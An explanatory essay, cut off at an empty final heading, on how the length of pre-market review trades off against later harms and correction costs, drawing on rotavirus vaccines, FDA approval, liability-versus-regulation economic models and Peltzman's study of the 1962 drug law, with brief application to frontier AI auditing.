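# Length of pre-market review and its effect on later harms and costs, from drugs and aircraft to frontier AI

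## What pre-market review is and which costs it shifts

In pre-market review, a regulator or testers it relies on examine a product before anyone may sell it. Governments require this for medicines, airliners and nuclear reactors, and some researchers want it for the most capable AI models. A longer or stricter review can keep a dangerous product off the market, but it also costs money and keeps useful products from people who need them. Two vaccines against the same childhood infection illustrate this tradeoff.

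Rotavirus causes severe diarrhoea in infants. On August 31, 1998, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which must approve drugs and vaccines before sale, licensed the first vaccine against it, Wyeth's RotaShield. The National Academies' *Case Study of a Mitigation-Selection Decision* reports that five of 10,054 vaccinated infants in the pre-licensing trials had developed intussusception, in which one part of the bowel slides into the next and blocks it, compared with one of 4,633 infants on placebo. This was only a weak warning, because a difference of that size easily arises by chance. Wyeth listed the condition on the package insert as a possible reaction. Routine use then showed that the vaccine caused roughly one extra case for every 10,000 infants vaccinated, and Wyeth withdrew RotaShield in October 1999.

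Merck was by then developing a rival, RotaTeq. Most new vaccines reach the market after tests on 5,000 to 10,000 people; Merck enrolled about 70,000 infants in a trial that ran for four years. *Evaluating the safety of a rotavirus vaccine* (Heyse, Kuter and colleagues, 2008) reports that an independent board learned, for each confirmed bowel case, whether the infant had received vaccine or placebo, and could recommend stopping the trial if the vaccinated group had too many more cases than the placebo group. In simulations, a vaccine with RotaShield's risk crossed that limit 85% to 91% of the time. The trial's size mattered because, at one extra case per 10,000, a trial that vaccinates 5,000 infants has about a 60% chance of containing no extra case. Six vaccinated infants and five on placebo developed the bowel condition within 42 days of a dose, and the FDA approved RotaTeq in February 2006.

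### Control before and after sale

Approval and certification are *ex ante* regulation, which is control before a product is released. *Ex post* regulation is control afterwards, through recalls, withdrawals, fines and liability. Liability is the legal duty to pay for harm a product has caused, and injured people usually enforce it by suing. In the United States, under a rule called preemption, federal approval can bar certain lawsuits under state law, so users of an approved product may have less protection later.

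The wait before sale consists of testing time, which the developer spends producing evidence, and review length, which runs from a complete application to the regulator's decision. Infection Control Today reports that Merck's studies of RotaTeq ran from 1993 to 2005. The FDA's *Clinical Review of New Biologics License Application STN #125122 RotaTeq* (Tiernan, 2006) states that the agency received the application on April 5, 2005, and its *Product Approval Information* page dates the approval to February 3, 2006. The review therefore took ten months, following twelve years of studies.

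RotaTeq's testing was unusually long, but testing takes longer than review for ordinary drugs too. *Use of Expedited Regulatory Programs and Clinical Development Times* covers new US drugs approved from 2015 to 2022. Median clinical development time was 6.0 years for drugs that used at least one of the FDA's faster programmes and 7.2 years for the rest. With review included, the medians were 7.0 and 8.3 years, so halving review length would save roughly six months.

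Correction costs are the costs of fixing a defect after release, including recalls, groundings, redesign and compensation. For an AI model, they include retraining it or rolling it back to an earlier version. Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems*, argue that finding a risk before release makes the remedy cheaper and more thorough, which is much of the economic case for controlling risks before release. They add that some drug side effects are nearly impossible to anticipate because they emerge only from complicated interactions in actual use. RotaTeq's approval reflected that limit, since even after the giant trial Merck had to commit to following about 44,000 more recipients, enough for an 80% chance of detecting a 2.5-fold rise in bowel cases.

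Delay also has costs, which have to be weighed against the costs of correction. While a product waits, users lose its benefits and developers lose revenue. Merck forecast that RotaTeq could earn as much as $500 million a year by 2009, according to the Center for Global Development's *FDA Approves RotaTeq* (2006). At that rate, a one-month delay would forgo about $42 million in revenue, although a developer may recover part of it later. For users, the National Academies' figures for RotaShield suggest that vaccinating about three million infants a year would have reduced the country's hospital stays by some 37,000 annually, after subtracting the bowel cases.

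Longer review reduces some of these harms and costs, but it also shifts them between people. The developer spends more on evidence and should spend less on recalls and compensation. Users wait longer for a safer product. But the infants left unprotected by a delayed vaccine are mostly not the ones who would be injured by a vaccine approved too quickly, so the gain to one group does not compensate the other.

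### Two ways to be wrong

A reviewer can approve a harmful product or hold back a good one by refusing it or taking too long. Carpenter and Ting, in *Regulatory Error with Endogenous Agendas*, follow the usual convention and call a bad approval a Type I error and a bad refusal a Type II error. Some newspaper writing reverses the labels, as in Williams's 2018 column *The Food and Drug Administration's Invisible Victims*, so plain words are safer.

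With a fixed body of evidence, a reviewer can lower the risk of approving a harmful product only by raising the risk of rejecting a good one, and vice versa. Under the design of Merck's trial, a vaccine as dangerous as RotaShield had a 9% to 15% chance of staying within the board's limits, and a vaccine with no added risk had a 6% chance of crossing them. Collecting more evidence can reduce both risks, but it keeps a good product off the market in the meantime. Economists treat the choice of when to stop collecting evidence as a stopping problem.

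One of the two mistakes is much easier to see than the other. Using data available in late 1999, the National Academies' committee estimated that keeping RotaShield on the market would result in about 15 child deaths a year in the United States, five or six of them caused by the vaccine. Removing it would result in about 30, all from rotavirus. The committee offered these numbers as an illustration, and the ranges overlap (6.5 to 24 deaths with the vaccine, 20 to 40 without it), but the central estimates imply that withdrawal led to more American deaths than it prevented. A doctor could have traced each vaccine death to a dose given days earlier, but nobody could have identified the 20 or so children the vaccine would have saved, because their deaths would have looked like any other death from diarrhoea.

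The imbalance was far greater abroad. Bhan and Green (2011), in *Balancing safety, efficacy and cost*, compare the same bowel risk with roughly 500,000 rotavirus deaths a year among young children in Africa and Asia. The American decision damaged the vaccine's prospects there too. *The first rotavirus vaccine and the politics of acceptable risk* (2012), a history that draws on meeting transcripts and interviews with former officials, describes this effect as foreseen but unintended. It also concludes that officials' worry about public confidence in vaccination generally did much to shape the decision.

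Critics of the FDA infer a standing bias towards caution. *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay* adds that the approval of a harmful drug tends to be corrected, because the injuries eventually show. A drug kept off the market produces no such evidence in its favour. *The philosophy of pharmaceutical regulation* (Mahlich, Riou and Verry, 2023), one of whose authors works in the industry, cites an older claim that FDA staff protect their reputation mainly by avoiding bad approvals. That is plausible, but the FDA also faces pressure to approve drugs faster. *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence* (Forrest, Lodge and colleagues, 2026), a review of the research, reports a study that linked wealthier patient groups and heavier media coverage to faster FDA reviews, with AIDS drugs as the leading example. People who already have a disease and know that a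 drug is waiting can draw attention to the delay, while parents of infants who will catch rotavirus next winter have no reason to organise.

The same imbalance affects the statistics. Researchers can count post-market safety events, meaning withdrawals, new severe warnings and official safety alerts issued after approval, but these harms are not always reviewers' mistakes. *When Public Health Goes Wrong* recounts Carpenter and Ting's earlier argument that a withdrawal is not necessarily a regulatory error if reviewers could not have detected the side effect. RotaShield is a borderline case. There is no equivalent count of good products held back. For instance, *Review time of oncology drugs and its underlying factors* judges a drug agency by its speed and its "right" decisions, defined as approvals of effective drugs that are not later removed from the market for safety problems, which leaves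 out good drugs wrongly refused.

### Four things "longer review" can mean

People who call for longer review may want more calendar time, more reviewer hours, more evidence or more independence from the maker. If the FDA had held the application for the rotavirus vaccine RotaShield for another year, the file would still have contained five cases of intussusception (a bowel obstruction) among vaccinated infants and one among controls. More hours of analysis would probably have changed little, since the agency had already discussed those cases at length. A much larger trial would have had a good chance of exposing the problem.

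Calendar time and reviewer hours can move in opposite directions. An application can wait in a queue for months without anyone reviewing it, and a regulator that hires more reviewers can examine it more closely and still finish sooner. Forrest and colleagues summarise one study in which approval times fell by 3.3 months for every 100 staff the FDA added.

A demand for more evidence mostly lengthens testing. The first 60,000 infants in the RotaTeq trial did not settle the safety question, so Merck had to enrol another 10,000. The FDA's ten-month review does not include any of that work.

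Independence concerns who does the checking and whose information they rely on, and it can differ completely between two reviews of equal length. FDA staff rechecked Merck's case counts and, in one analysis, found 198 rotavirus cases among vaccinated infants and 395 among those given placebo, compared with Merck's 202 and 400. The difference was harmless, but a regulator finds such discrepancies only by checking for itself. Under delegation, by contrast, a regulator lets the manufacturer's own staff carry out part of the review.

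In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) build a four-level scale around this idea for frontier AI models, the general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time. At the lowest level, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, they could rule out significant deception by the company, but Brundage and colleagues judged the top two levels not yet feasible. Much of this checking is pre-release evaluation, which means testing a model for dangerous abilities or behaviour before users get it.

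Evidence about one of these four changes is of little use for judging the others. Suppose researchers found that three extra months of review made no difference to later withdrawals. The files may simply have waited unread for those months, in which case the finding would not show whether a second statistician or a larger trial was worth paying for. Existing research also leans toward measuring speed. Of the 15 studies that Forrest and colleagues found on non-clinical influences on FDA approvals, ten used speed as a main outcome, and few assessed whether the decisions were good.

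### Why long reviews can look harmful

Regulators tend to spend longer reviewing products that worry them, and those products are more likely to cause harm or added costs later, however well they are reviewed. Because of this selection problem, the later records of products with longer and shorter reviews are not directly comparable, since the products already differed in risk before review.

An invented example shows how badly it can mislead. Suppose a regulator reviews 1,000 low-risk and 1,000 high-risk products, and a long review halves the chance of a later withdrawal for both kinds. The regulator sensibly gives most of the high-risk products a long review and most of the low-risk ones a short review.

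| Later withdrawals (invented figures) | Short review | Long review |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk products | 36 of 900 (4%) | 2 of 100 (2%) |
| High-risk products | 30 of 100 (30%) | 135 of 900 (15%) |
| All products | 66 of 1,000 (6.6%) | 137 of 1,000 (13.7%) |

Long review halves the danger, but to someone who sees only the bottom row, it will appear to double it. The bias can also run the other way. If regulators speed up review of drugs for serious illnesses, and those drugs are riskier to begin with, faster review will look more dangerous than it is.

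Comparing similar products, as the upper rows do, solves the problem only if the researcher can see which products were risky. Often the regulator knew something that was missing from the researcher's data. Better evidence comes from cases where something unrelated to the product changed the review, such as a new legal deadline or a file being assigned by chance to a more patient examiner.

### Which sectors require approval

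*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) describes approval regulation as a system in which companies must demonstrate that a product is safe before they may market it, and uses US regulation of drugs, aircraft and nuclear reactors as its models. Aircraft makers need approval for a design and again for producing copies of it, while reactor builders need a construction permit and an operating licence. Some medical devices need full approval, but many others take a lighter route. Patent examiners also decide in advance, though their mistakes lead to lawsuits rather than injuries.

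Cars follow the other pattern. US manufacturers certify their own models against federal standards, and the regulator relies on monitoring and recalls. By the early 1980s, recalls had covered millions of vehicles and tyres, as Weidinger and colleagues note. Outside testing of frontier AI fits neither pattern well. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues described testers who get non-public access through private contracts, with the developer able to influence what and when they test and what they publish.

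## Economic models of testing before release and correcting afterwards

An invented example illustrates most of the logic of deciding how long to test. A product has a 10% chance of being harmful. Each month of testing has a 30% chance of detecting a harmful product and never flags a safe one. Each month of delay costs 10, and releasing a harmful product costs 800.

The first month of testing has a 3% chance (0.1 × 0.3) of preventing a harmful release, so its expected gain is 24, against a cost of 10. The second month helps only if the product is harmful and the first month missed it, so its expected gain is 70% of the first month's, or 16.8. The third month's gain is 11.8. The fourth month's is 8.2, which is less than its cost, so testing should stop after three months.

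The expected gain from the nth month of testing is p × d × (1 − d)^(n−1) × H, where p is the initial chance that the product is harmful, d is the chance that a month of testing catches a harmful product, and H is the cost of releasing one. Testing should continue as long as this gain exceeds the cost of a month's delay. The best length of testing depends heavily on H.

| Cost of a harmful release | Gain from the first month | Best length of testing | Chance of still releasing a harmful product |
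|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 4.5 | None | 10% |
| 800 | 24 | 3 months | 3.4% |
| 8,000 | 240 | 9 months | 0.4% |

A tenfold rise in the harm, from 800 to 8,000, only triples the length of testing, because each extra month removes 30% of the remaining danger. The nine-month figure applies if the length of testing is fixed in advance. If the company instead drops the product once a test finds harm, so that further delay costs nothing, a tenth month is also worthwhile.

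Misjudging the harm raises the total expected cost (delay plus remaining harm) much more than testing for a month too long or too short. When the harm is 800, the expected cost is about 57 after three months of testing and 59 after two or four. A tester who prepares for a harm of 800 when the true figure is 8,000 will stop after three months and face an expected cost of about 304, compared with 122 after nine months. The opposite mistake, testing for nine months when the harm is 800, raises the expected cost from 57 to 93.

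A company that bore the full cost of delay and paid for every harm would choose the right length of testing without regulation. Much of the economics of regulation concerns companies that do not bear all of those costs.

### Where liability and regulation each fall short

*Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell 1984) gives two reasons why lawsuits can fail to discipline a company. The company may be unable to pay for the harm, or nobody may sue it. Lawyers call a party that cannot pay in full "judgment proof". *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell 1986) points out that firms as well as individuals can owe more than their assets and insurance cover.

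Both failures shorten testing in the example. Suppose the company bears the cost of delay but has only 300 in assets. It cannot lose more than that, so the first month of testing is worth 9 to it, and it releases the product untested. A richer company that puts the chance of a lawsuit at 50% would value the first month at 12 and the second at 8.4, so it would stop after one month.

Regulation avoids both problems because the company must comply before anyone is hurt. But a company often understands its product better than the regulator does, and a regulator that cannot tell companies apart has to set one standard for all of them. Regulation also costs money whether or not anything goes wrong, while court costs arise only after an injury.

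*A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) compares the two policies mathematically. Each party spends x on care, which lowers the probability p(x) of an accident, and parties differ in the harm h that an accident would do. The socially optimal level of care minimises x + p(x)h. Under liability, a party with assets y that expects a lawsuit with probability q instead minimises x + p(x) × q × min(h, y), so it takes too little care unless its assets cover the full harm and victims always sue. Under regulation, the best single standard is the level of care that suits a party posing the average harm, so parties posing less harm spend too much on care and those posing more spend too little.

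In Shavell's numerical example, potential harm is spread evenly between $10,000 and $100,000. Without liability, the best standard requires each party to spend $86.12 on care. With liability, the best standard depends on how well lawsuits work.

| Assets | Chance of a lawsuit | Better tool on its own | Best standard alongside liability | Parties the standard affects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $80,000 | 90% | Liability | $70 | Potential harm below about $13,000 |
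| $70,000 | 65% | Liability | $76 | Potential harm below about $31,000 |
| $60,000 | 50% | Regulation | $86.12 | All |

The standard can be lower when lawsuits work fairly well, because the more dangerous parties already exceed it for fear of being sued. Lowering it spares the safer parties some wasteful spending and does little damage among the others. When parties have assets of $60,000 and the chance of a lawsuit is at most 50%, the threat is too weak to make anyone exceed the standard, so liability adds nothing.

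The regulator sometimes knows more than the parties it regulates, particularly about medical or environmental risks that take specialist knowledge to assess. Shavell extends the model to a regulator with information the parties lack about a danger common to them all. A standard corrects the parties if they underestimate the danger, but if they overestimate it they may already be careful enough, and in one version of the example the best standard falls to zero.

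In *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation* (1987, published in the *American Economic Review* in 1990), Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen found a reason to combine safety regulation with liability even when every victim sues and every company can pay. They studied negligence, a form of liability in which a company pays only if a court finds that it took less care than the law required. The company has to guess what the court will require. It considers only the harm it expects to pay for, not all the harm that extra care would prevent, which makes it less careful than it should be. Extra care also improves its chance of escaping liability altogether, which can make it too careful.

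Whether a company takes too little or too much care depends on how uncertain it is about the legal standard. If it has little idea what a court will demand, a bit more care hardly changes its chance of winning a lawsuit, so it takes too little. Kolstad and colleagues give genetic engineering as an example of a new technology with this uncertainty. If the company knows the standard almost exactly, it tends to exceed it slightly to be safe. In the first case, a regulator can correct the shortfall by setting a minimum standard. This minimum should usually be lower than the level of care society wants, because the threat of lawsuits still leads companies to take more care than it requires.

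Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998), in a comment with the same title, showed that the argument needed one more mild assumption, which they supplied. *The complementary role of liability and safety regulation* extends the argument to cases in which courts cannot fully compensate the victim, as with death or serious injury, and potential victims can affect their own exposure to the risk. Negligence liability alone is inefficient in these cases too, and the best policy may combine it with a safety standard.

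Liability and regulation are therefore substitutes where one of them is enough alone, and complements where each can cover what the other misses. But the models by Shavell and by Kolstad and colleagues leave out time. In them, companies choose a level of care once, and nobody learns from the product's use.

### Testing, releasing, learning and withdrawing

*Regulation with Experimentation* (Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani 2018, published 2022) adds this kind of learning. In its model, a product is either good or bad for society, and nobody knows which. Evidence arrives continuously but is noisy, so confidence that the product is good can rise or fall.

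The first case is a regulator that controls everything and cares only about society's overall welfare. Before release, it pays for tests until its confidence in the product either falls to a lower limit, at which it abandons the product, or rises to an upper limit, at which it releases it. After release, ordinary use generates evidence at no direct cost, but users suffer in the meantime if the product is bad. If confidence drops to a withdrawal limit, the regulator permanently withdraws the product.

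The confidence limit for withdrawing a product lies between the limits for abandoning and releasing one. An unreleased product can still be worth testing at a confidence level that would justify withdrawing a released one, because the tests do not expose the public. The opening example works in a similar way if delay costs end once a test finds harm. With a harm of 800, the limit for release is then about 95.8%, and three clean months raise confidence from 90% to 96.3%, which is above the limit.

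In practice companies run the tests, and their interests differ from society's. The company in the model pays for all the testing and earns the same steady income whether its product is good or bad. Without regulation it would release the product immediately and never withdraw it. It may also not collect all the benefits of a good product. A vaccine, for example, protects people who never paid for it. The size of this uncollected benefit largely determines which form of regulation works best.

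**Liability.** The company pays a charge for as long as a bad product stays on sale. If it collects all the benefits of a good product, a charge equal to the full harm gives it the same incentives as society. If it collects only some of those benefits, the same charge makes it give up on testing too early, release too late and withdraw too early. The best charge is then smaller than the harm. With this smaller charge, the company still gives up on testing too early, and it now releases too early instead of too late, because it has less to gain than society from finding out whether the product is good.

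**Withdrawal orders.** Under a withdrawal order, the regulator removes a product once the evidence is bad enough, but the company owes nothing for the harm done until then. Henry and colleagues compare this with a liability charge that would lead the company to withdraw at the same point. The company tests more when it faces only a withdrawal order, because a bad product earns it money until the order comes, so it has more to gain from reaching the market. The effect on the release date is less clear, because higher earnings make waiting more expensive, but a product released on stronger evidence is likely to stay on sale longer. Henry and colleagues focus on cases where the cost of waiting matters more and the company releases sooner.

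Under authorisation, the regulator sets the limits for both release and withdrawal, and the company decides only when to give up on testing. A company that collects nearly all the benefits of a good product spends too long trying to get a doubtful one approved, because it would not bear the loss if the product were bad. The regulator can discourage this by making both limits stricter. A company that collects few of the benefits gives up too soon, and more lenient limits encourage it to continue.

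Where the company collects most of the benefits, a regulator with all these tools should set the limits that are best for society and use liability to discourage excessive testing. Where most of the benefits go to others, it should drop liability and approve products leniently. This supports preemption, which US law applies to some products, but only for those with large benefits to people other than the company.

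"Lenient" here means only that the bar is lower than the one a regulator would set if it also controlled the testing. It does not imply that any actual agency is too strict. A subsidy for testing could achieve the same thing without lowering the bar, but governments would have to fund it and would know less than the companies about what the tests cost.

Henry and colleagues argue that real regulation broadly fits their results. They rank benefits to outsiders as lowest for ordinary consumer goods, higher for aircraft and highest for drugs, and observe that reliance on approval increases in the same order. The fit is loose, and they do not measure these benefits in any of the industries. Drugs should receive lenient approval under this ranking, yet companies must put them through long and demanding trials. Henry and colleagues suggest that research subsidies make stricter approval affordable.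 That is possible, but it makes the theory harder to test.

### When a release is expensive to undo

In the basic version of that model, withdrawal costs nothing. *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control* (Ottaviani and Wickelgren, 2023) examines the case where undoing a decision is expensive. Its main application is mergers, which authorities can block in advance or break up later, but it extends the reasoning to drugs, genetically modified organisms and financial products.

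In this model, the regulator can block an activity or let it start. If it starts, everyone learns its true effect one period later. The regulator can then order the company to stop, but does so only if the remaining harm exceeds the cost of reversal. Some harmful activities therefore continue, even though the regulator would have blocked them if it had known their effects beforehand.

Ottaviani and Wickelgren show that blocking in advance is right only if the activity is harmful on average and reversing it would cost more than a certain amount. Suppose a product is equally likely to bring society a gain of 10 or a loss of 14 in the first period, and that the gain or loss in the second period is three times as large. On average the product does harm. If the regulator releases it and withdraws it only if it proves bad, the expected result is half of 40, minus half the sum of 14 and the reversal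 cost. If reversal costs less than 26, this result is positive and the product is worth trying. Between 26 and 42, the regulator should block the product, although it would still order a reversal if it had already let the product through. Above 42, a bad product would stay in place once released.

The cost at which blocking becomes worthwhile rises if the second period is longer or if the possible effects vary more around the same average. More uncertainty is therefore a reason to release the product and watch it, contrary to ordinary caution. This depends on reversal being possible, because the cost of reversal limits later losses. Cheaper correction also favors earlier release. In the opening example, if a quick recall cut the cost of a harmful release from 800 to 150, the best length of testing would fall from three months to none.

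The prospect of reversal also changes how companies behave. A company may never start a useful project if the regulator might undo it later, especially if the project would be least profitable when it benefited society most. The regulator can then do better by promising not to review the project again, or by compensating the company for a reversal. In other cases the threat of reversal improves behaviour. Ottaviani and Wickelgren suggest that Facebook may have limited the forwarding of WhatsApp messages to win goodwill with policymakers.

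A company can also deliberately make reversal harder, which is more troubling for a policy of releasing first and correcting later. The paper's example is Facebook's integration of WhatsApp into its own platform, which makes a break-up costlier. A regulator that relies on cheap correction should therefore ask who will control the cost of correction after release.

### Why a company may not look for harm early

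Ottaviani and Wickelgren assume that use reveals a product's effects automatically, but often someone has to investigate them. *Regulation and responsible innovation* (Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus, 2026) models who will do so. A company divides limited resources between developing a product and investigating its possible harms. The more it investigates, the more likely it is to learn how harmful the product is, but the less likely it is to have a working product to sell. Figueroa and colleagues mention OpenAI, which promised 20% of its computing resources to a team working on long-term risks, did not deliver them and later disbanded the team.

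The regulator in this model can act only after release. If the regulator knows how harmful the product is, it can ban the product or allow it in return for a fine. If it does not know, it can investigate within a fixed budget or try to impose a precautionary ban. The regulator considers consumers but not company profits, which tends to make it too cautious. Lawmakers can correct this by choosing the right fines, budget and powers to ban. But under any set of rules that makes the regulator act efficiently, the company spends nothing on looking for harm.

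The reason depends on the expected harm. If it is smaller than the product's total value to the company and consumers, an efficient regulator leaves the product on the market while its harm remains unknown, so any evidence the company finds can only lead to a fine or a ban. If the expected harm is larger than the total value, the regulator bans products of unknown harm, so a company might want to show that its own product is tolerable. But the regulator will investigate as much as it should only if the fine equals the company's entire profit, because otherwise the regulator gives too little weight to the value a ban would destroy. A fine that large would leave the company with no profit to gain from investigating.

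Lawmakers can get the company to investigate its product for harm only by making the regulator's decisions worse. They can let the regulator ban products without proof of harm, give it too little money to investigate, and cap fines below profits, so that a company that comes forward with evidence keeps some of its earnings. This is not always worthwhile. In one set of simulations, the product's total benefit is 2, of which consumers receive 1. When the expected harm is 1.49, the company should ideally devote 40% of its resources to investigation, but the best rules induce none. When it is 1.65, the best rules induce 38%, close to the ideal of 43%. If the expected harm is below the benefit to consumers, no rules in the model can get the company to investigate.

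Requiring evidence before sale gives companies an incentive to investigate. In the model, this incentive can be too strong, because a company that earns nothing without evidence will give up more product development than society would want. Figueroa and colleagues also consider it inefficient to place the whole burden of proof on companies, because that leaves the regulator's own ability to investigate unused.

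In another set of simulations, competition has mixed effects. A company without rivals devotes 47.5% of its resources to looking for harm. If two companies compete for the whole market and luck plays little part in who wins, neither devotes any. If luck matters a great deal, each devotes about 29%, and the chance that at least one finds out whether there is harm is about 50%, slightly higher than with a single company. This improvement occurs only if the companies share their findings and their products cause the same harm.

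The model concerns products that companies cannot easily modify after finding a harm, such as asbestos or lead paint. It therefore leaves out a strong reason to test early, because many companies test so they can fix what they find. The result is most convincing when a company expects to find a problem it cannot fix.

### The assumptions hardest to defend

For convenience, the opening example uses a constant detection rate, with each month of testing having a 30% chance of catching any remaining defect. This is probably wrong for many products, because some defects are easy to find and others hardly appear in tests at all. Suppose half of harmful products have a defect that testing catches with probability 0.6 a month, and the other half have one that it never catches. The first month still catches 30% of harmful products and brings a gain of 24, but the second brings only 9.6, so testing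 should stop after one month instead of three.

With a harm of 8,000, the best length of testing falls from nine months to four, and the expected harm remaining after release is about 410, compared with 32 under the constant rate. Longer testing of the same kind would barely reduce that harm, so the tester would need a different test, a larger trial or close monitoring after release.

The example also requires knowing how likely and how severe the harm is. Past cases may provide reasonable estimates for a familiar kind of product, but the estimated severity for a new technology may be little more than a guess, and the example showed how much a tenfold error can matter. The more elaborate models have the same problem, since Henry and colleagues, like Ottaviani and Wickelgren, assume that companies and regulators begin with correct probabilities.

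Another doubtful assumption is that the evidence is public. Henry and colleagues defend it for drugs, arguing that companies must disclose trial results and later side effects. But they also cite the painkiller Vioxx as a case in which the company failed to report some evidence of harm it obtained after approval. Figueroa and colleagues likewise assume that companies cannot hide what they find. They suggest that a regulator that suspected concealment would investigate more and ban products more readily, and that companies might respond by looking for evidence either more or less.

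Correction after release also works best when harm builds up gradually. In Henry and colleagues' main model, a bad product does damage steadily, so withdrawing it early prevents most of the damage. If the harm comes as a single accident, withdrawal comes too late to prevent it. They note that a one-off payment would then give the company no reason to withdraw the product, so the regulator would have to order the withdrawal. These models also treat release as all or nothing, whereas some models of AI adoption favour a gradual roll-out.

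The regulators in these models are also simpler than real ones. They pursue society's overall welfare or, in the work of Figueroa and colleagues, care only about consumers and fines. None of them fears blame for approving a product that kills someone, although in practice worries about public confidence helped end the use of RotaShield.

Finally, the delay in these models is mostly testing time. A month in which an application sits unread doesn't help reviewers catch harmful products, but it still costs 10 in the opening example.

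## The 1962 US drug law and the cost of waiting

In 1962 the US Congress passed a law that lengthened both drug testing and review. Economists have used the change to estimate the cost of waiting. Congress passed the law because of thalidomide, a sedative that many pregnant women took. Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)* attributes more than 10,000 birth defects worldwide to the drug.

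Thalidomide never went on general sale in the United States. Global Health NOW recounts that Frances Kelsey, an FDA official, distrusted the safety data from the drug company Merrell and kept asking for more. Merrell withdrew its application after the birth defects came to light. Waiting helped in this case because patients in other countries were already taking the drug, and their experience provided the evidence that Merrell's application lacked. Even so, about 20,000 Americans took thalidomide in loosely supervised trials.

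The FDA had therefore blocked thalidomide with powers it already held. Senator Estes Kefauver had been working since 1959 on a different problem, expensive new drugs that did not work as advertised. Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, doubts that Kefauver's reform would have passed without thalidomide.

Before 1962, a company had to show only that a drug was safe, and could sell it if the FDA did not object within at most 180 days. The 1962 Kefauver-Harris Amendments also required "substantial evidence" that the drug works for its stated use (FDA, *50th Anniversary of the Kefauver-Harris Drug Amendments of 1962*) and barred any sale until the FDA approved it. The agency nominally still had 180 days to decide, but if it missed the deadline, the drug now stayed off the market instead of going on sale. Companies also had to submit their plans for human trials,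 which the FDA could change or stop.

Before the law, a new drug took about two years to get from its first human trials to approval. Peltzman estimates that the law added at least two more. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank critical of the FDA, says that by 1976 development took nearly a decade and each drug cost 10 to 20 times as much as in the early 1960s. The law cannot account for all of that increase, and Peltzman attributes only a doubling to it. By his figures, research spending per new drug was already growing by 14.8% a year after inflation before 1960, and that trend alone would have raised costs about sevenfold between 1962 and 1976.

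### Peltzman's estimate

Companies introduced an average of 41.5 new chemical entities (drugs with a single chemical formula that nobody had sold before) a year in the United States from 1951 to 1962, but only 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. To estimate how many there would have been without the law, Peltzman fitted an equation to data from 1948 to 1962. It predicts the number of new drugs from prescription sales and spending on doctors about two years earlier, and from the number of drugs already developed. For the years after 1962, the equation predicts about 41 new drugs a year, so Peltzman attributed the whole shortfall of about 25 a year to the law.

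Losing those drugs would have done patients little harm if most of them were useless. Peltzman tested whether they were by tracking sales of new drugs over time. If companies had been exaggerating what their drugs could do, doctors would have prescribed them eagerly at first and then dropped them. But the new drugs of 1960 to 1962 held 8.3% of prescriptions in their categories one year after launch, and two years later they held the same share at a slightly lower relative price.

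Peltzman then measured the loss as consumer surplus, the difference between what buyers were willing to pay and what they did pay. Each year's new drugs produced about $52 million of surplus annually before the law and $10 million after it. At a 10% discount rate, losing $42 million a year indefinitely has a present value of $420 million. Wasted spending on ineffective drugs, which the law was meant to prevent, came to only $0.4 million in the first year by this method. After adjusting for changes in demand, Peltzman put the net loss at $330 million to $400 million for every year the law was in force. With further allowances for waste and weaker price competition, the law had the effect of a 5% to 10% tax on the $5 billion Americans spent on drugs each year.

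### Objections to the estimate

The equation that predicts 41 new drugs a year is based on only 15 annual figures. It doesn't include a measure of scientific opportunity, so it cannot rule out that chemists were running out of easy discoveries. It also cannot separate the law's effect from that of thalidomide itself, which might have made companies and doctors more cautious under any law. The number of new drugs had already fallen from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before the law passed. The equation accounts for that drop, but this is weak evidence for the equation because Peltzman fitted it to those same years.

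The welfare estimate depends heavily on how sensitive buyers are to price. Two ways of fitting the same data produced estimates that differed tenfold, and Peltzman used the midpoint. Weighting small and large drug categories equally reduced the estimated annual loss by about a third.

A deeper problem is that Peltzman relied on buyers to judge the drugs, even though Kefauver's complaint was that they couldn't. Doctors might keep prescribing a useless drug if most of their patients recover anyway, so steady sales don't show that a drug works.

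Peltzman anticipated this objection and looked at what experts thought. The American Medical Association's 1971 drug guide gave him grounds to question 16 of the 80 drugs it covered that were introduced from 1960 to 1962, but only 9 of the 94 introduced from 1964 to 1970. The share of doubtful drugs halved, although a difference of that size could be chance. Peltzman argued that even on pessimistic assumptions, the money wasted on doubtful drugs before 1962 was only about a third of the surplus from new drugs, so eliminating all that waste would not have covered the loss. His argument gets some support from hospitals, where specialist committees often choose the drugs. Hospitals were slow to buy the new drugs of 1960 to 1962, but doubled those drugs' share of their spending over the next three years.

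The 1973 calculation also leaves out unusually harmful and unusually beneficial drugs, so it doesn't account for the possibility of another thalidomide. Peltzman covered both kinds of drugs in a companion study and concluded that including them made the net loss larger.

### The drug lag

A comparison with Britain helps separate the law's effect from other causes, because British companies drew on the same science and Britain also had thalidomide victims. Peltzman cites figures from William Wardell, whose 1972 paper was titled *The Drug Lag*. For each new drug introduced in Britain, the United States introduced 1.13 in 1960 and 1961, but only 0.52 from 1966 to 1971.

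The ratio fell by 54%, while Peltzman's equation implies that the law cut American introductions by 66% over the same years. Peltzman argues that the British comparison understates the effect. Many British drugs came from companies that also sold in the United States, and these companies would have abandoned some projects when American approval became too expensive. That is plausible, but it also means that Britain was not a proper control, because the law affected drug introductions there too.

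"Lag" is a slightly misleading word for these figures. If every drug had arrived two years late, American introductions would have dipped for two years and then recovered. Instead, the rate stayed low through 1971, which suggests that many drugs were not being introduced at all or that delays kept growing. Simple counts also give a breakthrough the same weight as a minor variant, so they cannot show how much patients lost.

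The law may also have changed who develops drugs. In *Consumer Protection Regulation in Ethical Drugs*, Grabowski and Vernon argue that regulation was a major reason pharmaceutical research became more costly and risky, and find that innovation became more concentrated in large multinational companies.

The harm from delay also varies greatly with the product. *Peltzman Revisited*, which applies Peltzman's question to recent policy, finds unprecedented net benefits from the accelerated approval of vaccines in 2020, when each month of waiting prolonged the pandemic.

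### Life-years gained and lost

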